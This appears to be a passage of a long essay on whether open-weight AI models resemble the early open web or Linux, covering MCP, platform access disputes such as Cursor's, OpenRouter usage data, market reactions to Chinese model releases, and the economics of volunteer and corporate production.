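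Use then moved gradually to the web. Lee reports in *Where Have all the Gophers Gone* that the web made up 0.002% of traffic on the main American internet backbone in January 1993 and ranked 127th among sources of traffic. By September it had risen to 16th, still behind Gopher in 10th. In 1993 as a whole, Gopher traffic grew by 997% and web traffic by 341,634%. The web pulled far ahead around the middle of 1994, and Gopher traffic began to fall within a few months. These figures somewhat overstate the web's use relative to Gopher's, since a web page with pictures generates more traffic than a Gopher menu.

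Gopher grew about elevenfold in the year the University of Minnesota introduced licence fees, so the fees probably didn't drive many existing users away. They probably mattered more to people who were deciding what to build next. Berners-Lee wrote that rumours of a licence "provoked a general re-evaluation" of Gopher. These people had less to fear than they thought, because the protocol was always free and only Minnesota's own programs carried a fee. But the university explained this badly. As late as September, McCahill (1993), in *article in september 20th issue of INFOWORLD*, was correcting a magazine that had told readers they would owe a fee if they built their own Gopher server.

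### What else favoured the web

The web also became much more attractive in 1993, when the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that showed pictures within the text and had a button for going back to the previous page. Mosaic could open Gopher menus too, so people could switch to it without losing access to Gopher. Search engines soon indexed web pages and mostly neglected Gopher, whose own index covered only titles and for a long time ran on two servers. Faster modems in 1994 then removed much of the advantage of plain text.

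Lee thinks technology explains only part of the outcome, because programmers could have added most of these features to Gopher. He argues that the Minnesota team kept too many decisions to itself and that outsiders built their own software. Twelve developers at the University of Iowa wrote Panda, a program that handled Gopher, the web and several other systems, but they contributed nothing back to Gopher. Lee also credits publicity and the standing of CERN and the Illinois centre, which had more influence on the internet's direction than a campus information system did.

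The absence of a fee only partly explains why the web beat Gopher. Lee counts Mosaic among the commercial tools, and Netscape, whose browser soon replaced it, charged businesses and kept its source code closed until 1998. People had little objection, because anyone could write a competing browser for the same pages. The University of Minnesota charged for the programs most people used to run Gopher servers and left them unsure what it might charge for later. The Gopher software now carries the GNU General Public License, according to Debian, but the change came long after the web had won.

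### How control returned

The web's protocol delivers pages but lacks much of what people wanted from AOL. It does not identify the person requesting a page, so every site had to run its own accounts until 2008, when Facebook began letting people use their Facebook accounts to sign in to other sites. It also does not collect money. Its designers reserved an error code, 402, for "Payment Required", but never specified how anyone would pay. Apple already had the card details of millions of music customers when it opened its App Store in July 2008, and it generally took 30% of sales.

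Moderation is difficult on an open network because nobody can remove spam or a malicious program for everyone, the way Facebook can delete a post or Apple can reject an app. Distribution became harder as the web grew, and Google's ranking came to determine which sites people found. Google paid to be the default search engine on phones and browsers because most people keep the default. It spent $26.3 billion on these payments in 2021, most of it to Apple, according to evidence in an American antitrust trial.

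RSS and XMPP, two open protocols, lost ground in the same way. RSS lets a site publish a list of its new articles, which any reader program can collect. Facebook and Twitter offered a similar stream along with friends, comments and ranking, and they earned advertising money that nobody earned from RSS. Google closed its popular RSS reader in 2013. XMPP is an instant messaging protocol that lets users of different services write to each other, as with email. Google supported it from 2005 but dropped connections to other services in 2013 with its next messaging product, Hangouts. Spam was one difficulty, and a company that controlled both ends could add video or change the design without waiting for other services. RSS survives in podcasting, where listeners can still choose among many apps.

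Two law professors built theories on this history. Jonathan Zittrain, in *The Future of the Internet* (2008), calls a system generative if a broad range of people can use it, without permission, to make things its designers did not foresee. His main examples were the personal computer and the internet. He argued that this openness also let in viruses and fraud, and that frightened users would switch to appliances whose makers kept control after the sale. One such appliance was the first iPhone, which did not officially run other companies' programs.

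The App Store opened a few months after Zittrain's book appeared, and it complicates his account. James Grimmelmann and Paul Ohm object in *Dr. Generative* (2010) that systems have several layers, and that restricting one can make another more generative. Apple's review probably made people more willing to install software from strangers, which gave small developers a large audience. Zittrain was still right about control, since those developers depended on Apple's permission.

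In *The Master Switch* (2010), Tim Wu describes a longer cycle. The telephone, radio and film each began with amateurs and small firms, then came under the control of one or a few companies until a new technology or the government reopened the field. He feared that the internet would go the same way. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours free markets, replied that governments had created or protected many of these monopolies, for example when American regulators shielded the telephone company AT&T from competition. Wu describes much of that help himself, so the objection mainly weakens the claim that markets produce the cycle on their own. Wu's cases still show that an industry's open beginning is a poor predictor of whether it will stay open.

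### What courts and the European Union changed

In August 2024 an American federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying for default placement. His remedy of September 2025 was milder than the government wanted. Google could keep its Chrome browser and continue making those payments, but it could no longer demand exclusivity and had to share some search data with competitors. He was restrained partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. In April 2025, in a case brought by the game company Epic, another judge found that Apple had defied an order to let apps direct customers to cheaper payment options outside the App Store. She barred Apple from taking any commission on those sales. In December an appeals court upheld the finding but allowed Apple to seek some fee.

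The European Union's Digital Markets Act has applied to the largest platforms since March 2024. It requires Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU and WhatsApp to connect with competing messengers that request it. The first two to connect, in November 2025, were the little-known BirdyChat and Haiket. A law can force a company to open connections, but this one came after almost everyone a European wants to message had joined WhatsApp. AI regulators would face the same problem if they waited until most people had settled on one assistant.

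### An open protocol beneath a closed directory

AI companies have already built an open protocol and put closed layers on top of it. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for connecting AI assistants to outside data and tools, such as a company's calendar or database. With a common protocol, connecting ten assistants to a hundred tools takes 110 connectors, one for each assistant and each tool, rather than a thousand, one for each pair. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced support soon afterwards. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up under the Linux Foundation.

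Anthropic's transfer of MCP resembles CERN's decision, since competitors will more readily build on a protocol that none of them owns. Anthropic also gave up little, because it sells access to Claude, and every new tool that supports MCP makes Claude more useful.

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced apps inside ChatGPT, built on MCP. Two months later it opened a directory and invited developers to submit apps. Anyone can publish a tool that follows MCP without asking OpenAI, but OpenAI reviews what goes into the directory and controls how ChatGPT suggests apps during a conversation. This gives OpenAI the same position Apple has with its App Store. Open weights alone would not change that, because a company could run an open-weights model inside an assistant and still decide which apps its users saw.

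### The Cursor decision

Companies that build on a closed model depend on its developer's goodwill. Cursor, a popular programming tool, offered models from several developers. SpaceX, whose AI division competes with OpenAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 for $60 billion. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and provide no new ones before then. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, since Elon Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company had violated them. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

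Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", International Business Times reported in *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Customers could keep using them in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. OpenAI extended the deadline and then, on 2 December, agreed to keep supplying the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. The new agreement has stronger protections over how OpenAI's models and their outputs are used, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

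Anthropic did this before OpenAI. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, another programming tool. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI. Nobody could have cut a browser company off from the web this way in 1995, because CERN had no contract with Netscape to cancel.

Open weights offer similar protection. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model published by Moonshot, and Moonshot cannot switch off Cursor's copy. But Moonshot is Chinese, and UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor told two US congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models. The protection also covers only the version already published. Moonshot could keep its next model closed, leaving Cursor with an ageing one.

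### Websites that block AI crawlers

The open web is becoming less open because of AI. Since 1994 websites have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, which pages to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. Most sites welcomed search crawlers because search engines sent them visitors, but AI assistants often answer questions without sending the user to a site. In June 2025 Cloudflare found that Google's crawlers fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent back, compared with about 1,700 for OpenAI and about 73,000 for Anthropic.

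On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites that newly joined its service. It also started testing a system that lets sites charge for each page a crawler fetches, using the HTTP 402 status code, which had been unused since the 1990s. Sites have more difficulty blocking Google, because its main crawler gathers pages both for search and for the AI summaries above the results. A site that blocks this crawler also loses most of its visitors from search.

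Publishers have a fair complaint, since they used to get visitors in return for letting crawlers copy their pages, and that exchange has largely broken down. But charging every crawler, a defence aimed mainly at the largest companies, could harm the most open projects more than anyone else. OpenAI and Google can pay for text or sign licences with large publishers. A university or a non-profit such as Ai2, which publishes its training data, has less money and often no right to republish what it licenses.

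### Whether weights resemble a protocol

A protocol gains value as more people adopt it. In 1993, each new website made browsers more useful, and each new browser user gave websites a larger audience. Wide adoption adds much less to the value of a model. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines to summarise records gets nearly the same summaries whether ten other hospitals use that model or ten thousand. A popular model does attract more tools and adapted versions, but the hospital can do without most of them and can switch if a better model appears.

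Switching models is fairly easy even when they are closed. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 to shut down on 11 December 2026, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) advises that most programs need only a new model name, after a check of a few settings. However, the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input, and versions that customers had fine-tuned stop working on the shutdown date. As TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) points out, an open model on one's own server never gets retired.

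AI models are easy to replace, which helps open-weight models enter a market because closed models have no installed base like the one that protected Windows, but it also means open-weight models can lose users just as quickly. HTTP, the web's protocol, became harder to displace with every site that used it, and no open-weight model has a comparable hold on its users. The history of the web is therefore better evidence for open protocols such as MCP than for open weights. An industry could have open protocols and closed models, much as the early web had an open protocol and mostly closed browsers.

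Weights are more like the code that CERN gave away. Developers could build on that code without worrying that CERN might charge for it later, while uncertainty about future fees did Gopher a lot of harm. A model gives developers the same assurance if its licence is as unconditional as CERN's statement. Llama 2's licence was closer to the University of Minnesota's terms for Gopher, because it required the largest services to ask Meta for separate terms.

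This assurance matters more to companies that build products than to the people who use them. Cursor could have lost OpenAI's models with little damage because it had others to offer. Its customers would have more trouble leaving an assistant that held their files, payment details and years of conversations, even if every model it used were open.

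## Whether open models are becoming standard infrastructure, as Linux did

Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta was taking steps towards open-source AI "becoming the industry standard". Linux is a standard in several senses. It is one shared project, with Google, IBM and a student with a laptop all running versions of the same kernel. It offers a common interface, so a program written for Linux will usually run on any similar machine running Linux. It is also the default choice on servers. Open models could become a standard in only one of these senses.

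### One kernel and many model families

A company that makes a network card writes a driver, the code that lets the kernel operate the card, and sends it to the kernel's maintainers. Once they accept it, later versions of Linux support the card everywhere. Hardware makers do this work willingly because they only have to do it for one kernel.

Open-weight models have no such common core. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss are rival products. Developers can't copy an improvement from one to another as they would copy code, because Qwen's weights, for example, don't work in Kimi. Qwen comes closest to a shared base. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models adapted from it. But interest in a new open model usually peaks right after release and lasts about six weeks on average. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy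 access to hundreds of models, the lead among open models passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi and then changed again, according to the investor Tunguz.

Companies can keep up with these changes because the models have nearly identical interfaces. Most hosting services accept requests in a format that OpenAI designed for its own closed models. This common interface helps explain why users can leave open models as easily as closed ones.

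### The software beneath the models

The software used to build and run AI models resembles Linux much more. PyTorch, a library for building and training models, began at Facebook and moved to the Linux Foundation in 2022. Shared programs also handle inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. vLLM serves many users at once from data-centre chips, and llama.cpp runs compressed models on laptops. Nagle and Yue (2025) note in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that hosting companies rely on vLLM so widely that they have to compete on what they add to it. Chip makers have reason to support these programs, as they had with Linux. According to Hugging Face, most models still run best on Nvidia's chips, but the common libraries increasingly support AMD's too.

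All of this is ordinary source code. Engineers at competing companies can read it, correct it and merge their changes, so it isn't surprising that it developed as Linux did. But its success is weak evidence that open weights will become standard, because closed developers use it too. OpenAI adopted PyTorch in 2020 and kept its models closed, much as Google built a closed search engine on Linux.

### Meta's changes of course

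Meta published the first Llama in February 2023 and became the main American sponsor of open weights. In 2024 Zuckerberg explained that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue". IBM had funded Linux for the same reason. He also said on a podcast that year that a large enough change in capabilities might make release unsafe. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

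In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists as available only through Meta's own service. Three months later Meta put version 1.1 into public preview, and Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Meta had begun selling access to a model, so his 2024 argument no longer fully applied. Publishing Muse Spark's weights would let other companies sell the same model for less.

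On 10 August 2026 Meta changed course again and published Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta distilled it from the closed Muse Spark. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg repeated his 2024 warning about concentrated power in an essay, and that Meta said it would also open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.2 would be released in a few weeks and called Meta's AI strategy "struggling".

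Linux never depended on one company in this way. If IBM had lost interest in 2005, the kernel would have lost some good programmers, but Red Hat, Intel and others could have continued from the latest version. A community can keep even an abandoned program up to date for decades. When Meta turned to closed models, people could still use and fine-tune the Llama models they had, but those models would fall behind newer ones. Users could not produce the next Llama because they had neither Meta's training data nor the money to train a base model of that size.

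Companies have only weak immediate reasons to keep publishing open models. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs to developers. Developers must therefore expect a later return, and they may stop publishing if that expectation changes.

Users have some protection if one developer stops releasing open models, because there are many others. Baidu, which had favoured closed models, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and MiniMax also turned to open releases. Chinese models made up 41% of the platform's downloads over the year, so the supply of open models did not depend on Meta. The supply will continue only if several companies still find it worthwhile to publish their models.

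### What OpenRouter can measure

Nobody knows how much people use open models overall. Closed developers keep their usage figures private, and downloaded models don't transmit usage data. Researchers therefore rely heavily on OpenRouter, which forwards each request to the model the customer chooses and publishes usage in tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge. Nagle and Yue collected its daily figures from May to September 2025 and found that closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue.

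Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market for model access. Its customers are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models, which probably raises the share of open models in its data. The data leave out chatbots such as ChatGPT and large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also leave out open models that people run on their own machines, which lowers the open share. Nagle and Yue think that, on balance, the data make open models look more popular than they are.

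People have quoted these figures carelessly. When Mozilla announced its first report on open-source AI in July 2026, it claimed that open models power "roughly a third of real-world AI usage" but capture 4% of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cited the same report for 20% of usage and 4% of revenue. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026), an article on the report, explains that the third is the open share of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, while the 20% and the 4% both come from the previous summer. Mozilla had combined usage from one period with revenue from an earlier one, and had presented data from a single marketplace as "real-world" usage.

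Open models have gained a great deal on OpenRouter since then. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimated the share of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The second edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranked the models used in August.

| Period | Measure on OpenRouter | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | Open models' share of tokens | about 20% | Nagle and Yue |
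| May to September 2025 | Open models' share of revenue | about 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| Late 2025 | Open models' share of tokens | nearly a third | Shrivastava |
| Week of 19 January 2026 | Four US laboratories' closed models, share of tokens | 62% | Taboga |
| Week of 20 July 2026 | Four US laboratories' closed models, share of tokens | 23% | Taboga |
| August 2026 | Open models among the ten with the most tokens | 8 | Mozilla |

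Token counts give more weight to models used for long jobs. A coding agent may read thousands of lines of code to complete one task, while a short question to a chatbot uses few tokens. In June 2026 the five models that processed the most tokens were all open, but Google still had the largest share of requests, at 28.7%. DeepSeek overtook Google on requests in August, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

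Traffic to the four American laboratories' closed models also grew, from 0.34 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. That is nearly a fortyfold increase, while total traffic grew about a hundredfold. Among developers who can switch easily, open models are becoming the default for long, token-heavy work. OpenRouter's data can't show whether banks or ministries are making the same choice.

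### The savings that buyers left unclaimed

Nagle and Yue wanted to know why customers paid so much more for closed models. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones in their weekly averages, and about eight times as much over the whole summer ($1.86 against $0.23 per million tokens). Yet open models reached about 90% of the closed models' scores on a test of graduate-level science. Some open models were better and cheaper. For example, an open Qwen model beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at less than a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

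The economists calculated what this cost in three steps:

1. For each week of a 14-week period, they looked for closed models that an open model beat on both test score and price.
2. They moved all the usage of each such closed model to the better open one and worked out the new bill. Depending on the test and on how they chose the replacement, OpenRouter's revenue fell by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%.
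3. They applied the median to the whole market for model access, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025 from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. This gave unclaimed savings of $24.8 billion a year. Other estimates of the market, with the other percentages, gave between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

The calculation compares models only on test scores and price. Customers may also want reliable service, a contract or a supplier outside China, and Nagle and Yue say they can't separate such reasons from habit or ignorance. The calculation also assumes that other buyers behave like OpenRouter's customers. Buyers could have made some of the savings by switching to cheaper closed models that would have served them as well.

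The economists also calculated the reverse case, which has attracted less attention. If open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model of equal quality, they would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year. That range is a closer estimate of what open models were saving people in 2025. Nagle, who is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, also co-wrote the $8.8 trillion estimate for open-source software. Both headline figures assume a market that nobody expects to see.

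The later figures still support part of his case. Customers moved a lot of work to open models within a year, which they would not have done if they had needed something only closed models could provide. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Some of the underuse of open models that Nagle and Yue measured probably occurred because customers had not switched yet.

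### From trying a model to relying on it

Mozilla's report also includes a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers by the research firm SlashData (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). Of these developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those who adopted open models had put them into production, meaning regular use in a working product, compared with 63% of those who adopted closed models.

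Money seems to help companies put closed models into production more than open ones. According to Shrivastava, 54% of the smallest companies that adopted closed models had them in production, compared with 73% of those with more than 1,000 employees. For open models, the figures were 53% and 57%. The difficulties with open models that developers named most often were the cost of computing (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%), while only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

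Linux had similar difficulties in the 1990s, when companies could download it but had nobody to call if it failed. Red Hat and IBM then sold that support. Open models could follow the same course, and may need to, because Mozilla found that AI projects reached production 67% of the time with help from an established supplier and 33% of the time when a company worked alone. Mozilla signed the industry letter of July 2026, so it has a side in this debate, but it published these unfavourable results along with the favourable ones.

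### How far open models trail

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model with earlier leading models and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This standard is lenient, because an open model counts as matching the leading model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations Epoch uses to allow for measurement error. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

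Epoch warns that even this estimate of the lag may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A month earlier, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs.

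Open models used to lag further behind closed ones. Llama 3 405B matched GPT-4 after more than a year, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of one independent coding test. Epoch AI earlier found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so its newer figure shows no further narrowing.

Mozilla's calculation is more hopeful. It compares models by the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time. The best closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones do, a lead of about 4.4 months. But the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The forecast is fragile, though, because catching up would take about ten years if the length for closed models doubled every four months instead.

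### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Even if open models catch up with closed ones, the profits may go elsewhere. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, studied this by comparing share prices around two Chinese releases. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Each came close to the best closed models of its time, but R1 was much cheaper. It cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview. Kimi K3 cost $3 and $15, roughly half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it used more tokens per answer, so a standard set of tests cost only 29% less than with Sol, and it ran at less than half Sol's speed.

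Investors reacted to R1 only after several days, once early usage figures and outside analyses had spread, so Taboga measured the change from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. Investors reacted to Kimi K3 almost immediately, and he measured that change from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July.

| Share or index | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
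| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | no figure | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost most. Taboga argues that R1 changed investors' view of what AI costs to produce. DeepSeek claimed to have trained it very cheaply, and if that was possible, the world might need fewer chips. With Kimi K3, investors learned instead that there was another good supplier at the usual price. That hurt Zhipu, which had published the best open-weight model until then, and MiniMax. Alibaba and Xiaomi also publish open models, but they can earn money from AI through shops, phones or cloud services, and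 their shares hardly fell. Futures contracts linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet listed, fell by 5.0% and 1.8%.

Taboga doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of either release. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. This other news could have hidden part of the effect or exaggerated it. Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, so the table can't show whether R1 would have hurt them just as badly.

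He concludes more broadly that open weights redistribute profit within the industry without eliminating it. Customers buy a service, which also includes servers, connections to their data, software that lets the model carry out tasks, and a company accountable when something goes wrong. Publishing weights supplies none of these. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Demand for chips kept growing after R1 despite the fears of January 2025, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

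Taboga finds the same pattern in the 1990s, when free web servers helped to create a commercial internet whose businesses then bought closed databases and other paid software. He adds that open weights come from companies with strategies, and that firms such as Sun lost heavily when their main product became free. His results suggest that an open-weight developer could be the next to suffer such losses. Companies that sold versions of Linux shared a kernel, so Red Hat's improvements also helped its competitors. Moonshot and Zhipu share very little, and a better model from one makes the other's less valuable.

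### Whether a free follower can take the lead again

Linux, which appeared in 1991, also trailed closed Unix for years before displacing it. Open models' four-month lag in 2026 is much smaller than the one Linux overcame, and many buyers don't need the best model if a cheaper one does their work well enough. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. By contrast, they thought hardly anyone had used DeepSeek's earlier R1 model for valuable work.

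But Linux was following a slower target, because the main tasks of an operating system changed little from year to year. Linux also kept each improvement as the basis for the next, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to pay for new training to match each advance by closed developers. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that copying closed models is also becoming harder. Distillation used to need only a model's answers, but much of the value now lies in the practice tasks and simulated environments used to train agents, which closed developers can easily keep private. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that, if the accusations of distillation are true, open models have relied on research that closed laboratories paid for. That would help open models follow closely, but not lead.

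Linux could overtake Unix without new ideas from Unix vendors because its own contributors and sponsors could develop it further. To overtake closed models in the same way, open-weight developers would need to fund more of their own research, and Kimi K3's price suggests that those who reach the frontier will want to charge for it. On this evidence, the market will most likely divide. Open models would become the default where slightly older capability is enough and high volume makes price important, while closed models would keep the work where customers will pay for a lead of a few months. Interconnects expects something similar, with a few closed laboratories as dominant as today's cloud providers and the income from open models spread across many companies. Linux reached a comparable position on servers while Windows kept the desktop, but Linux was a single project that its users could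 continue without any particular sponsor.

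## Who pays: volunteer production and the cost of training a model

Linus Torvalds wrote the first Linux kernel on a home computer in 1991 without having to raise a large sum, and other people added to it piece by piece while using it. A base model, by contrast, costs millions of dollars to train before anyone can use it. Developers of open models therefore need either a way to split that cost among many people or a single funder willing to pay it.

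### Benkler's conditions

The best-known theory of how thousands of people can build something without an employer comes from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler (2002), in *Coase’s Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*. In the 1930s, the economist Ronald Coase had explained that people form companies when giving orders costs less than bargaining on a market. Free software mostly ran on neither prices nor orders. Benkler called this third way of organizing work commons-based peer production. He thought its main advantage was that people choose their own tasks, because they usually know better than a manager what they are good at and what interests them.

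He argued that peer production thrives where a project has three characteristics:

1. It is modular, meaning that people can produce each component independently of the others and at different times.
2. Most of the modules are small. Someone with a free evening can then finish one, and even a weak motive is enough. It helps if there are larger modules too, for people who want to do more.
3. Integration is cheap. Somebody has to combine the pieces and keep out incompetent or malicious ones, and if this costs too much the project fails or its organiser has to start charging for the result.

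In one of his examples, tens of thousands of people mapped craters on Mars in sessions of about five minutes, doing work that full-time scientists would normally do. But novels are hard to write this way because the chapters depend on each other.

The theory also assumes that equipment is cheap. Benkler wrote that for more than 150 years, publishing and broadcasting needed costly presses, transmitters and studios, so whoever could finance these organised the work. Cheap personal computers removed that need, and human creativity became the main scarce resource. In the abstract of an earlier version of the article, Benkler wrote that the limits on peer production are modularity, the size of the modules and the cost of integration, not the total cost of the product. A high total cost is therefore no obstacle if people can divide it into small enough pieces.

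### Who writes the Linux kernel

The kernel meets these conditions well. A driver for a sound chip has little to do with a file system, so their developers can work without waiting for each other. The changes are small and numerous. In the 70-day cycle for version 6.19, released in February 2026, 2,141 developers contributed 14,344 changes, an average of fewer than seven each (Corbet 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*). The kernel can also use contributors who don't stay. Of 5,424 developers who first contributed between 2019 and mid-2022, 36% took part in only one release.

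Changes to the Linux kernel pass through a hierarchy of maintainers, each responsible for part of it. A maintainer reads a proposed change, asks for corrections and passes it up the hierarchy. Git software merges the accepted changes automatically. Reviewers formally endorsed 56% of the changes in version 6.19.

But few of these people are volunteers. Corbet also counted the changes by employer:

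| Employer | Share of changes in Linux 6.19 |
|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% |
| Google | 7.7% |
| Red Hat | 5.8% |
| Renesas Electronics | 5.2% |
| AMD | 4.3% |
| Consultants | 2.7% |
| No employer | 3.9% |
| Unknown | 9.8% |

Even if all the developers whose employers are unknown worked unpaid, volunteers would have written less than 14% of the changes. For version 6.16, half a year earlier, LWN attributed 6.5% of changes to developers with no employer and 8.8% to developers whose employers were unknown, so volunteers wrote at most about 15%. Companies also pay for much of the integration. Meta's employees wrote 2.6% of the changes in 6.19, but as maintainers they approved 11.8% of those that passed through someone other than the author.

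At least 227 employers paid for work on version 6.19 of the Linux kernel, and none of them carries much of the kernel's cost. Intel, for example, pays for the drivers it needs. The picture of Linux as a gift from amateurs is therefore out of date, and people who use it to argue for open weights are relying on the wrong part of the history. The arrangement is still growing. Version 7.2, released in August 2026, had a record 2,652 developers, according to BayLibre (2026), a company that contributes to the kernel. Benkler's conditions explain why the arrangement works for companies as well as for volunteers, since a company also finds it easier to pay for a small, separate piece than for the whole.

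### Why pretraining is hard to share

Pretraining, which produces a base model, costs much less than rewriting the world's widely used open-source software would. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index that the computing cost about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek put the cost of the base model behind R1 at $5.576 million, but that figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and later analyses questioned DeepSeek's claims. By the Harvard estimate, rewriting the open-source packages would cost about $4.15 billion, more than 20 times as much as the computing for Llama 3.1 405B. So the total cost can't be what stops a community from training such a model.

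The difficulty lies in dividing the work, as a calculation for Llama 3.1 405B shows. A common estimate is that training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

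Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. It therefore needed

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

A good consumer graphics chip might sustain 5 × 10¹³ operations a second. At that rate, one chip would take about 24,000 years (7.6 × 10¹¹ seconds) to complete a training run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

But 100,000 people with such chips could in principle do the arithmetic in about three months. Volunteers have pooled computing on this scale before. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that rate, the operations needed to train Llama 3.1 405B would take about six months.

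Folding@home could use so many machines because each could simulate its own piece of the problem for hours and send back a short result. Training a model doesn't divide like that. At two bytes each, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, while the largest consumer graphics cards have 32 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more memory than the weights alone. Sending the weights once over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 18 hours.

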